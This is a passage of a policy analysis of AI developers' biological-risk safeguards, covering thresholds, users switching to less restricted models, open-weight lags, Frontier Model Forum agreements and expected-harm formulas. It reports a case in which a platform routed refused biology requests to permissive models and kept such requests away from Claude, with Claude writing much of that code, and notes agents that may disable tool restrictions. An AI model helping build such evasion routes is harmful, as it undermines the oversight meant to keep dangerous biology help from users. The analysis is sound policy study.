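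Competitive and regulatory pressure is the hardest explanation to assess, because companies have little reason to admit to it. Competition may have raised standards in 2025, although Anterola and colleagues worry that it lowers them. After Anthropic's announcement, a rival with a comparable model and weaker safeguards would have had to explain the difference. The EU's duties for the most capable general-purpose models also began to apply on 2 August, one day after Google DeepMind published its card, and companies had known that date for a year. The only evidence for either pressure is this timing. None of the three companies gave either one as a reason for its decision, and Anthropic had made its plans months earlier.

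### Has the convergence lasted?

The companies still apply safeguards, but they no longer agree about which thresholds their models have passed. Anthropic has continued to treat its leading models as past the lower threshold. OpenAI appears to have done the same, since by April 2026 it was using its biological tests to rule out that its models had passed the upper one.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, concluded in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that its new model had reached neither the capability threshold nor the alert threshold. It added that later analysis had shown that Deep Think was also below the capability threshold.

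Part of this change came from Google DeepMind (2025) revising its thresholds on 22 September, between the two releases. The old threshold was based on whether a model significantly increased a poorly resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties, while the new one is based on how much expected harm the model adds. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Deep Think on a set of laboratory questions and about the same on SecureBio's virology test, yet only Deep Think set off the alert. A reader who saw only which model set off the alert might wrongly conclude that Google DeepMind's models had become less capable.

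Google DeepMind also had better evidence by then. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro saved time for technically trained users but gave less trained users little help and sometimes hindered them. The company also considered early results from a laboratory trial with novices, which the Frontier Model Forum coordinated and partly funded, although the trial used older models. The new finding could therefore be a fair correction of an overly cautious first judgement. Google DeepMind argues that its revised framework tracks real-world harm more closely. That is a reasonable aim, but the change makes the company's results difficult to compare with its own from three months earlier, and even harder to compare with another company's.

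In practice the difference has been smaller than the classifications imply, because Google DeepMind kept its CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution. But the company could relax them without contradicting its own finding about the model, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI would first have to explain why their models no longer belonged above the lower threshold.

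## Do strict safeguards help if a less restricted model is available?

Strict safeguards usually still help, but less than the number of requests they block suggests. If an equally capable alternative is easy to access, they may not help at all. There is reasonable evidence on how capable the alternatives are, but very little on how often blocked users look for them. A developer that expects its refusals to achieve nothing also has less reason to maintain strict safeguards.

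### The substitution argument

Substitution happens when a user blocked by one provider turns to another. According to the substitution argument, if several models are equally capable and users can switch between them freely, society gets only the protection of the one with the weakest safeguards.

Suppose a third hypothetical developer, Cedar, joins Aster and Birch. Their models are equally capable, and each company receives 1,000 hazardous requests. Aster blocks 95% of them, Birch 80% and Cedar 40%. Suppose also that Aster and Birch would block everything Cedar blocks. If nobody switches models, Aster answers 50 requests, Birch 200 and Cedar 600, for a total of 850.

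Now let a share s of blocked users try Cedar. Cedar would answer 550 of the requests that Aster blocked and 400 of those that Birch blocked, so the total becomes

850 + 950 × s

If everyone switches, 1,800 of the 3,000 requests get an answer. The overall block rate is then 40%, the same as Cedar's.

| Hazardous requests answered | Nobody switches | Half switch | Everyone switches |
|---|---|---|---|
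| Original block rates | 850 | 1,325 | 1,800 |
| Aster improves from 95% to 99% | 810 | 1,305 | 1,800 |
| Cedar improves from 40% to 60% | 650 | 925 | 1,200 |

If nobody switches, a one-percentage-point improvement prevents 10 answers at either company. If half switch, it prevents 5 answers at Aster or 20 at Cedar. If everyone switches, it prevents none at Aster or 30 at Cedar. Strengthening the strictest provider therefore helps unless everyone switches, but strengthening the weakest helps more if anyone switches.

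Protection can be weaker than the weakest provider's if the companies block different requests. If their blocks were statistically independent, a user who tried all three would fail only 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.40 = 30% of the time, compared with 40% at Cedar alone. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, call exploiting such differences "safeguard arbitrage". Under the same assumption, Aster's improvement would help a little even if everyone switched, because the other two would also block some of the additional requests that Aster blocked.

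The example also assumes that the two models are equally capable. If Cedar's model gave only half as much useful help, a user who switched from Aster would lose the other half, so Aster's safeguards would keep some of their value even if everyone switched.

### Are the alternatives as capable?

Open-weight models are the most important alternatives, because no company can close a user's account on a model that runs on the user's own machine. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On 29 May 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had earlier estimated a gap of three months and 7 points.

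Other measurements give a wider range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post that compared public tests with private ones, concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn a four-month lag into nearly eight months. The post also warns that private testers often use open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse and make the gap look larger than it is. Interconnects, a newsletter, reports a gap of three to seven months on Epoch's index since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, but objects that standard tests use simple set-ups instead of the tools that models are trained to work with.

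A lag of several months is fairly well established for general ability but may not hold for biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes tests that OpenAI ran before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. Other companies' open-weight models did about as well. On Epoch's index, by contrast, gpt-oss-120b is more than 6 points behind o3 and 9 behind GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later.

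The two scales are not directly comparable, and the biology test may have been poor at distinguishing between good models, since the best ones all scored within five points of the estimated level of human experts. But models can be nearly tied in one ability even when an index that averages many abilities shows a gap between them. The lag in biology could also be longer than average, for example if the developers of open-weight models removed hazardous material from their training data.

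The substitution argument is probably strongest for the lower of the two biological thresholds. Claude Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic treated as past that threshold, scores 143 on Epoch's index, and GPT-5 scores 150. An open-weight model released in April 2026 scores just under 152. If biological ability has even roughly tracked general ability, anyone can now download a model comparable to the ones that prompted the safeguards of 2025. At the upper threshold, the most advanced closed models may still have abilities that no downloadable model has, so blocking access to them has more effect.

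Some developers also narrow the gap by training on a rival's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company's research found that distillation can transfer dangerous biology abilities even when the copied conversations contain little biology. The original model's safeguards do not transfer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude, but the finding is plausible because much of a model's usefulness in biology comes from general reasoning.

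### Do blocked users switch?

The best direct evidence comes from the same Anthropic report, published in September 2026. It describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before.

In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus spread more easily and escape immunity. A military research institute would have hosted the work. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in places where Anthropic does not offer its own. The platform's developer knew that these customers disliked refusals and had built a feature that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

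Anthropic closed the accounts and told the affected companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days. The developer then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models, and added a test that failed if any request Claude would normally reject reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code after the developer described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

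This is almost exactly what the substitution argument predicts. One developer had made switching nearly effortless for all of the scientists, so they did not need to find another model themselves.

In another case, a researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan work on a virus with pandemic potential. Classifiers blocked this subject on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used only its weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that they gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less help than a stronger model would have given. The safeguards reduced the help in this case because the less restricted models were weaker. Anthropic could not see whether the researcher also used another company's model.

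In the other three cases, the classifiers let most of the work through. Anthropic designed them to keep novices from making known weapons, and these users were professionals working on something else, so they had little reason to switch to a less restricted model.

The two cases show that switching happens, but they can't be used to estimate the share s in the formula, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and could observe only its own side of them. Everyone involved was a working scientist, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. A lone attacker might be more determined than these scientists, but would probably have no platform developer to arrange alternative models.

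### What switching costs the user

A novice who moves to a weaker model may not be able to tell when its advice is wrong. An expert loses less by switching because they can check the answers. Running a large open-weight model privately also takes money and some technical skill. Beam, which the American developer Reflection AI released in November 2026, has 501 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary laptop. Many users would therefore rely on a hosting company, which could monitor their activity or close their accounts.

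Blocking a request can also draw the provider's attention to the user. Anthropic discovered the platform because its classifier had blocked one grant application. A strict provider that investigates what it blocks and warns others may therefore do some good even if every blocked user eventually gets an answer elsewhere. The worked example leaves out this benefit, which could shrink. The platform's developer later tried to keep such requests away from Claude altogether, and if that succeeds, Anthropic will see fewer of them.

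### How much do refusals differ between developers?

Substitution also requires that some providers answer requests that others refuse. Researchers have compared developers in a few published tests, but a detailed ranking would help anyone looking for the least guarded model.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory study that finished testing in July 2025 covered 13 downloadable models and 5 closed ones. The lab asked them hazardous biology and chemistry questions to measure what they knew and how often they declined to answer, and tested whether they could find mistakes in laboratory procedures. It had doubts about most of the models but placed none at the level where it would recommend suspending development or deployment. It found that newer models were gradually becoming less safe in cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion between AI agents, but did not list biology among these areas.

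Marshall and colleagues published a more specialized test in July 2026. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote 542 prompts by hand, and each had to pass three rounds of review. A model should refuse 398 of them when the user is a member of the public. Of these, 249 concern the small part of biology most relevant to a catastrophe, and 149 concern dual-use research that a verified scientist might reasonably ask about. A model should answer the other 144, which are harmless or only sound dangerous.

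Marshall and colleagues report that some models freely provide high-risk information while others refuse ordinary science questions, which supports the assumption that a blocked user can find a more permissive model. They also looked for cases where one model refuses questions that another answers, and suggest that developers could use their test as a minimum baseline. But a test like this covers only direct questions. It doesn't measure uplift or what account monitoring would catch later.

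Developers' own figures are harder to compare. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These are averages over many kinds of harm, on tests the company chose. Another developer's model could have the same 88.9% average but refuse or redirect far more or far fewer harmful biology requests.

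### Why downloadable weights limit any agreement

Suppose Aster and Birch agree to block 99% of hazardous biology requests, but Cedar has already released its weights. Cedar cannot usefully join the agreement. It can add refusal training to its next model, but people already have copies of the current one and can retrain them to stop refusing. In the worked example, Cedar's 40% block rate could fall to nearly zero for a user skilled enough to retrain the model. If everyone switched to such a copy, nearly all 3,000 requests would be answered, whatever Aster and Birch had agreed. Reflection AI's refusal rate for Beam has the same limitation because it applies only to the model as released.

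If the provider of a hosted model discovers a gap in its classifiers, it can fix the gap for every user the same day. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological tasks, calls for particular care with open-weight models because developers cannot recall them. It supports a proposal to leave the most dual-use abilities out of widely available models and offer them to accredited researchers whose identity the provider has checked.

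An agreement among hosted services can keep from users only the abilities that the best downloadable model lacks. If open-weight models are four months behind in biology, such an agreement keeps each new ability away from unvetted users for about four months. That might be long enough to prepare other defences, but the protection is temporary unless the agreement also covers future open-weight releases.

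### The race to the bottom

Strict safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate customers. Marshall and colleagues cite a test of 32 models in which the models that blocked more harmful prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks on its safeguards. It says this policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

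Suppose two AI developers, Aster and Birch, are each considering biology classifiers that would annoy some customers. Aster would lose 5% of its customers if only it used them, but almost none if Birch used them too, because the annoyed customers would meet the same classifiers there. Birch is in the same position. Both companies might accept a rule that bound them equally, but neither would want to go first. If both had safeguards and one relaxed them, the other would lose customers until it did the same. Vague thresholds make this harder to stop, as Anterola and colleagues argue, because a company can weaken its safeguards in practice while still claiming commitments much like its competitors'.

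The developer of the platform in Anthropic's report treated refusals as a product defect and took its business elsewhere, so the commercial pressure to loosen safeguards is real. But this doesn't show that any AI company has weakened a biological safeguard to match a rival. Some evidence points the other way, since three companies strengthened their safeguards within months of each other in 2025, and Anthropic later put tighter biology restrictions on Fable despite the cost. A race to the bottom is a reasonable worry, and it could grow if profits shrink or the least restricted models catch up.

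### Marginal-risk clauses

The leading developers acknowledge that their safeguards depend on what others do. Google DeepMind, for example, adds the caveat that other organizations need to provide similar protection. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of safety as "a collective action problem", and OpenAI uses the term "marginal risk" for the risk that its model adds to what already exists.

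Google DeepMind's statement is about how much good its safeguards can do, and does not by itself excuse the company from applying them. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, by contrast, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and announce the adjustment publicly. This is a marginal-risk clause, which lets a developer judge its model's risk against what other available models already allow.

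Meta used similar reasoning for an open-weight programming model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that the model did no better than comparable open models on biology and chemistry tests, and concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to increase the risk of a catastrophe.

The worked example supports such clauses. If everyone switches, Aster's improvement from 95% to 99% prevents no hazardous answers, yet Aster still pays for it and working biologists still face more false alarms. Being stricter alone could even do harm. If frustration with Aster led 200 of its 1,000 hazardous users to start at Cedar, and nobody switched later, they would receive 120 answers where Aster would have given them 10. A company that loses customers this way also has less money for safety research and less influence over industry standards.

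One objection is that each company can use another's lax safeguards to justify its own. In the uplift trial described earlier, 20 in 100 people completed the task with a web browser. Suppose safeguards are compulsory for any model that raises the success rate by at least 10 percentage points over the best existing alternative. Aster releases a model with which 26 in 100 people succeed. Birch measures its model against Aster's and releases it at 32, and Cedar follows at 38. Each model adds only 6 points, so none requires safeguards, but the success rate has nearly doubled. A baseline fixed in a particular year, before Aster's release, would have made safeguards compulsory for Birch's model, which is 12 points above the web browser.

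Meta's comparison shows how easily such a chain could form. Its reference models included OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's own earlier release, Llama 4 Maverick. A company can thus help set the baseline against which it later judges its own products. In this case, the new model was no better than the reference models, so it did not raise the baseline for the next developer.

A marginal-risk clause also assumes that blocked users can easily switch to another model, which is the part of the substitution argument with the least evidence. If only half of them switch, Aster's improvement keeps half its value. Outsiders may also be unable to check a company's claim that a rival's model is just as dangerous. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the US government finalized a voluntary testing framework by early August 2026 but had not published it in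 September. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the test results.

The case for counting a less restricted model as part of the existing risk is much stronger when its weights are open than when a rival hosts it. Nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have copied, so counting them makes sense as long as the open model matches the new one in biology. A competitor can still tighten the safeguards on a hosted service, and treating its current weak safeguards as permanent gives both companies a reason to leave their safeguards unchanged.

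## What have developers agreed on together?

Leading developers have agreed on a shared vocabulary for biological risk, and six of them exchange information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Most of this work happens in the Frontier Model Forum, whose papers classify tests and safeguards but don't require members to use them. Developers have not agreed on how much uplift is too much, or on any safeguard that all of them must have.

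### Who belongs to the Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the same six members, which do not include xAI, DeepSeek or Reflection AI.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale to join. It must also publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the models' risks, have a review process that could delay or suspend a release, and help fund the Forum for at least three years. These criteria tend to exclude the companies that matter most when blocked users switch developers. If those users turn to a developer with no review process, a rule that applied only to Forum members would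 not cover that developer.

The Frontier Model Forum's biology group draws on members' own biosecurity staff and on outside specialists in fields such as virology and pandemic preparedness. The Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* page says the group aims for a shared understanding of threats, tests and safeguards, along with "common approaches" to thresholds. Specialists review each paper before publication because a paper about misuse could give an attacker ideas. The papers report what the participants broadly agreed on and don't name anyone who disagreed, so an outsider can't tell whether a vague passage reflects weak evidence or one company's objection.

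### A common language for tests

In December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum classified biological safety evaluations by method and by subject. In a benchmark, a model answers a fixed set of questions or completes fixed tasks. In a red-team exercise, people probe the model interactively, often by simulating an attack. Uplift studies belong to a third method, the controlled study. The Forum then divided the subjects into four:

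| Subject | What the evaluation measures |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge | General facts and concepts, including in biology |
| Scientific reasoning | Research tasks with several steps, such as reviewing papers or reading figures |
| Hazardous biological knowledge | Detailed or practical knowledge needed at some stage of making or using a weapon |
| Automated processes | Ability to carry out such stages without a person |

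Developers run many of these evaluations before adding safeguards, to find out what the model can do. The Forum uses a separate term, "safeguard evaluation", for testing what the model still reveals with safeguards in place. The distinction is useful because the same model can look alarming in the first kind of test and harmless in the second.

The classification identifies what kind of test a developer ran, but not how good it was. Two companies can both report a benchmark of hazardous biological knowledge even if one used much harder questions. The Forum set no pass mark and chose no standard question set. Direct measurements of uplift were also uncommon by then. Of the 18 public sources listed in the Forum's appendix, 12 included a benchmark and only 6 included a controlled study.

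### What to publish and what to hold back

Comparing two developers' results takes more than a pair of scores. A reader would want to know what the tasks were, who took part and how hard the testers worked to bring out the model's full ability. Some of those details could help an attacker, for example by revealing which part of a weapons project AI makes easier. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), published in March, the proposed answer is to divide the information into three tiers:

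- **Public:** the research question, general method, participants' backgrounds, main findings and limitations.
- **Trusted networks,** such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers: full descriptions of the threat, detailed methods and detailed interpretation of the results.
- **Private,** usually meaning the model's developer and sometimes a government agency: specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private datasets.

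Information in the public tier is enough to understand a study but often not enough to repeat it. For instance, the detailed methods of an uplift study are kept private or shared only within trusted networks, so the public cannot check whether two companies gave their volunteers equally hard tasks, though another developer might be able to.

The right tier can also depend on the result. A developer would normally name the model it tested, but the Forum advises against this if the test exposed a serious weakness that an attacker could exploit. This is sensible for any single study, but across many studies it would bias the public record towards reassuring results. Some experts wanted fuller disclosure whenever a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need the details to check the claim. Many also wanted developers to publish how they had enhanced a model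 for testing, but the Forum did not find enough agreement to recommend it.

The Forum calls its guidelines "general rather than absolute", and companies still report in their own ways. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, biological evaluations are still hard to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.

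### A shared threshold with loose edges

In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum described an emerging consensus among its members, who share a concern about AI helping non-experts obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. The lower biological threshold covers essentially this kind of help.

The threshold is the most substantial agreement in the Forum's biology papers, but it is weaker than it first appears. The Forum recommends using it mainly to inform decisions about further assessments or safeguards, since an attacker would still face practical obstacles. A company could accept that its model had reached the threshold and respond with more tests.

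Members also defined non-experts differently. OpenAI defined a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft described a person with a science or engineering education as medium-skilled, and put significant help to low-skilled people in a higher risk category. Two companies could therefore both promise to watch for help to non-experts but test their models with quite different volunteers.

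The Frontier Model Forum listed abilities that would suggest a model had reached the threshold, ranging from assessing ideas to carrying out biological research independently. It did not specify how many of these a model must show or what mix of evidence would be enough to decide. The Forum's *Publications* page lists no later paper devoted to biological thresholds through July 2026, more than a year after the Forum suggested agreeing on what "significant" uplift means.

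### A catalogue of safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum published its catalogue of safeguards in July 2025. The catalogue groups safeguards by function, and separately by whether they operate at the level of the model, the system around it or society at large. The Forum does not assign a level to every safeguard, so the levels below follow from its definitions.

| Function | Level | Example | Members' frameworks that mention it |
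|---|---|---|---|
| Limit what the model can do | Model | Filtering training data | Some |
| Shape how it behaves | Model | Refusal training | All |
| Detect misuse and intervene | System | Automated monitoring of requests and answers | All |
| Control access | System | Releasing the model in stages | Some |
| Support outside defences | Society | DNA synthesis screening | Not counted |

The reasoning model that checks ChatGPT agent's answers about biology shows how the two classifications can be used together. As a safeguard, it detects misuse and intervenes at the system level. OpenAI's test of it, which found a catch rate of 84%, was a safeguard evaluation that used a benchmark of hazardous biological knowledge. Britain's AI Security Institute ran a red-team exercise when it looked for ways around the agent's protections. Another developer could describe a similar safeguard and similar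 tests with these labels, though the labels wouldn't help either company judge whether a catch rate of 84% was good enough.

All six members' frameworks mentioned refusal training and automated monitoring, so these are the closest thing to a minimum in current practice. That minimum is weak, because a simple keyword filter and a purpose-built classifier both count as monitoring. The Forum says its list is not prescriptive and makes no claim about the best combination of techniques, since researchers are still working out how well each one resists attack. In 2025, the Forum listed identity checks for users as experimental or proposed, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now all vet users for access to some capabilities.

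The Forum notes that an outright refusal may lead a malicious user to vary their approach and become harder to spot, so a developer may sometimes prefer to monitor a conversation instead of refusing. Harmonizing refusal rates by requiring every company to refuse at least a fixed share of hazardous requests would limit that choice.

### When an AI agent uses biological tools

The next of these papers, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, came a year later, in July 2026. It concerns AI agents, which can plan a task, use other software and complete many steps with little supervision. That software includes biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data such as genetic sequences. Using these tools often requires skill in both biology and computing, and an agent can supply part of that skill.

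The Forum separates two risks. An agent could let more people use existing abilities, or it could increase the maximum possible harm by letting sophisticated groups do things that were previously impractical. These risks roughly match the lower and upper biological thresholds, but the Forum does not propose a threshold for an agent and a tool working together.

Such a threshold would be hard to write, because two products that seem acceptable separately may be dangerous in combination. If the agent's developer and the tool's makers each test only their own product, both might miss the problem. The Forum therefore wants evaluators to test the two together. It also wants developers to monitor whole sequences of actions, since a single request may reveal little. It cites experimental work suggesting that restrictions built into a tool are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore or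 disable them.

The Forum does not settle who should run these joint tests or what result should stop a release. It accepts that AI developers cannot monitor biological tools in general, many of which are openly available. An agreement among AI companies could cover how their agents use such tools, but not the tools themselves.

### What became of the Seoul commitments

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds.

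Most signatories published a framework. More than a dozen leading developers did so after signing, and all six Frontier Model Forum members had one by June 2025, according to the Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

Companies have done less well at keeping their promise to define intolerable risk. The Forum distinguishes between the ability that should cause concern and the risk that a company will accept once safeguards are in place. Companies describe the ability in some detail, but for the remaining risk, OpenAI asked whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms. An outsider would struggle to show that a company had failed any of these tests. Stelling and colleagues also gave companies low grades for defining acceptable risk.

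### How members share threats and weaknesses

The Frontier Model Forum's most concrete achievement is an information-sharing agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what the agreement covers: flaws in models, including ways around their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorized access; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with CBRN weapons. Before the agreement, the Forum had already helped get findings from Anthropic and OpenAI to the right researchers at other companies.

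Sharing is voluntary. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve a classifier or design a test. The Forum also built legal and technical safeguards to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law, which limits what rivals may coordinate.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, by February 2026 members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should answer dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, with datasets for testing the answers. This guidance could do more to harmonize safeguards than any of the public papers, because it deals with what models tell users. The Forum planned to say more about it later in the year. Until it does, outsiders cannot judge how strict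 the guidance is or whether members follow it.

The agreement's main limit is that it covers only members of the Forum. It seems designed for findings like Anthropic's discovery of a platform that sent biology requests to a competitor's model, but if that competitor were outside the Forum, Anthropic would have to warn it some other way. The Forum intends to try sharing information with other frontier developers and is exploring what it could share with governments.

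The Frontier Model Forum is warier of compulsory reporting. It argues that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to legal reporting duties, and that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better. This concern is fair, but it also serves the members' interests. A regulator setting a common minimum standard would learn a lot from near misses, but under this approach would see them only if companies chose to share them.

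### Does anything bind a member?

None of the Forum's five biology papers binds a member to a number or a minimum safeguard. The membership criteria are firmer, since they require a review process that could delay a release. But they don't specify what finding should cause a delay, or what happens to a member that ignores such a finding.

The Frontier Model Forum came closest to proposing a shared minimum standard in its June 2025 report on thresholds. Its members disagreed about baselines at the time. Anthropic and OpenAI used a fixed year, while Amazon, Meta and Microsoft used whatever was already available. The Forum suggested that developers could commit to safety standards at least as stringent as the current baseline across the field, and share enough about their safeguards to make this workable. This would stop one company from falling behind the rest, but the minimum would drop if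 they all relaxed their standards together. The Forum presented the idea as "one approach" and left the question open.

This caution is defensible because a number chosen on thin evidence could be badly wrong, and companies that had built their safeguards around it might be slow to change it. The Forum's leadership also describes a more modest role than setting rules. Its executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), told Congress in June that he had joined because industry needed trusted channels to inform the public and policymakers about AI's capabilities and risks. Panjabi (2026) argues in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that AI biosecurity needs clear triggers for action before a crisis.

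AI executives have been more willing to support binding rules for sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA than for their own companies. In June 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly called for laws to prevent the use of AI to create bioweapons, according to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*. Their letter asked Congress to make the sellers screen orders and keep records, according to Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*. Two policy organizations arranged the letter outside the Forum, and several DNA suppliers also signed it.

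## Can biological risk be measured the same way for every model?

Biological risk cannot yet be measured the same way for every model. Evaluators can give every model the same questions, and could put several through the same laboratory trial, but nobody can turn the results into a reliable estimate of how much harm a model would add. Anterola and colleagues made the most developed attempt in July 2026. For cyberattacks, their method led to a trigger that outsiders can check, but for biology it led to a list of missing evidence. The largest studies so far supply only part of that evidence.

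### Expected harm, step by step

In Anterola and colleagues' formula, N is the number of attempts per year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from a success. For each route to an attack:

added harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

They add up the results for all routes and multiply the total by the factor for the release condition.

In an example with invented numbers, 20 people a year attempt an attack by some route without AI, each with a 1% chance of harming 500 people. The expected harm is 20 × 0.01 × 500 = 100 people a year. A new model on a public service raises the number of attempts to 24 and the chance of success to 1.5%. The expected harm is now 24 × 0.015 × 500 = 180 people a year, so the model adds 80.

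| Release condition | Invented multiplier | People harmed per year because of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Vetted users | 0.2 | 16 |
| Public service | 1 | 80 |
| Downloadable weights | 1.5 | 120 |

If a regulator set the limit at 20 people a year, the developer could offer this model to vetted users, but could open it to the public only with safeguards strong enough to cut that multiplier from 1 to 0.25. The method is attractive for harmonization because a regulator could hold two companies to one limit even if their safeguards had little in common.

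The result depends heavily on guesses, though. If the true number of attempts, both with and without AI, is a tenth of the number assumed, the added harm falls from 80 people to 8, even though the model is the same. Even a perfect uplift study would improve only the estimate of P.

### Why cyber risk gets a trigger

In cybersecurity, Anterola and colleagues had a good proxy for P, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that a model either completes or doesn't. Their lowest proposed trigger is that a model completes the whole attack at least some of the time. The tester must fix in advance the number of runs, the software around the model, and a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). None of the pre-2026 models they list had ever completed the attack. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, so both would have met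 the trigger.

The fixed budget matters because the same model looks more capable when it can use more tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on this test by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

A single lucky run can still satisfy the rule, which Anterola and colleagues tried to prevent by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. With the type of interval they chose, the lower end is above zero as soon as a model completes one run. Requiring a lower end above 5% would fix this, but the rule would then no longer cover GPT-5.5, whose lower end is about 3%.

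The trigger doesn't depend on the harm calculation, which is an advantage because that calculation is uncertain. It starts from an estimate of $500 billion in cybercrime damage a year, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and many of the other inputs are assumptions. Using the central estimates, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows to keep the added harm under $1 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues offer this as a target for auditors to test and don't claim that any existing vetting programme meets it.

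### Why biology does not

Researchers can eventually check cybersecurity estimates against breach reports and new test results, but in biology they can't observe any of the three factors. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in the modern era that N is effectively zero, nobody has recorded a success rate for the full process, and the harm is hypothetical. Experts can still make structured estimates, but they can't check them against real attacks. Nobody can run a full test either. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the research organization RAND, told the Financial Times, in an article republished by The Irish Times, that "you can't test someone actually building a bioweapon".

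Anterola and colleagues therefore divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of getting through each:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆

AI models already help a great deal with planning, where the main barrier is information. Other stages depend on materials, equipment or practical skill, and measured gains across the whole process remain small and uncertain. Some argue that better planning adds little to the overall danger as long as those other stages stay hard.

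Help with an easy stage of an attack can double the chance of success while adding little risk in absolute terms. Suppose an attack has three stages with chances of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, so that 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If AI makes the first stage certain, 2 in 1,000 succeed. Anterola and colleagues give a doubling of risk as an example of a future biological trigger, but they count only uplift concentrated at the physical and practical stages. This keeps the trigger from applying to every chatbot that can summarize a textbook, but ignoring a doubling because it came from planning help is a policy choice that the formula doesn't justify.

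They have reservations of their own about the argument. An attacker may have several ways through a stage, which makes it less of an obstacle than any single way suggests, and laboratory automation could turn some practical barriers into informational ones. The evidence they say is missing includes:

- a test that covers the whole process, that current models haven't already mastered, and that more than one company has validated;
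- expert estimates of success at each stage, with and without AI, which give a range of uncertainty and which several companies accept;
- agreed AI tests for the later stages, since current ones concentrate on information and laboratory troubleshooting;
- more studies of help to experts, on which the upper biological threshold depends.

A computer could use the stage estimates to simulate an attack many times, with different plausible values each time. The trigger would be met if, for example, AI at least doubled the chance of success in a tenth or more of the simulations. A consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, is working on the evidence gaps in connection with the EU AI Act.

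### What a high test score means

Question sets are the cheapest tests to run and the easiest to repeat. The best known in this field is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) reports that leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, novices with AI help 28%, and the latest models on their own 55% to 61%.

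When a model scored below experts on such a test, a company could reasonably argue that it wouldn't help a novice much. Models now outscore experts on most of these tests, so that argument no longer works, but a high score doesn't show that a model would help a novice much. Novices using AI achieved barely half of what the newest models achieve alone, though this may be partly because the novices used older models.

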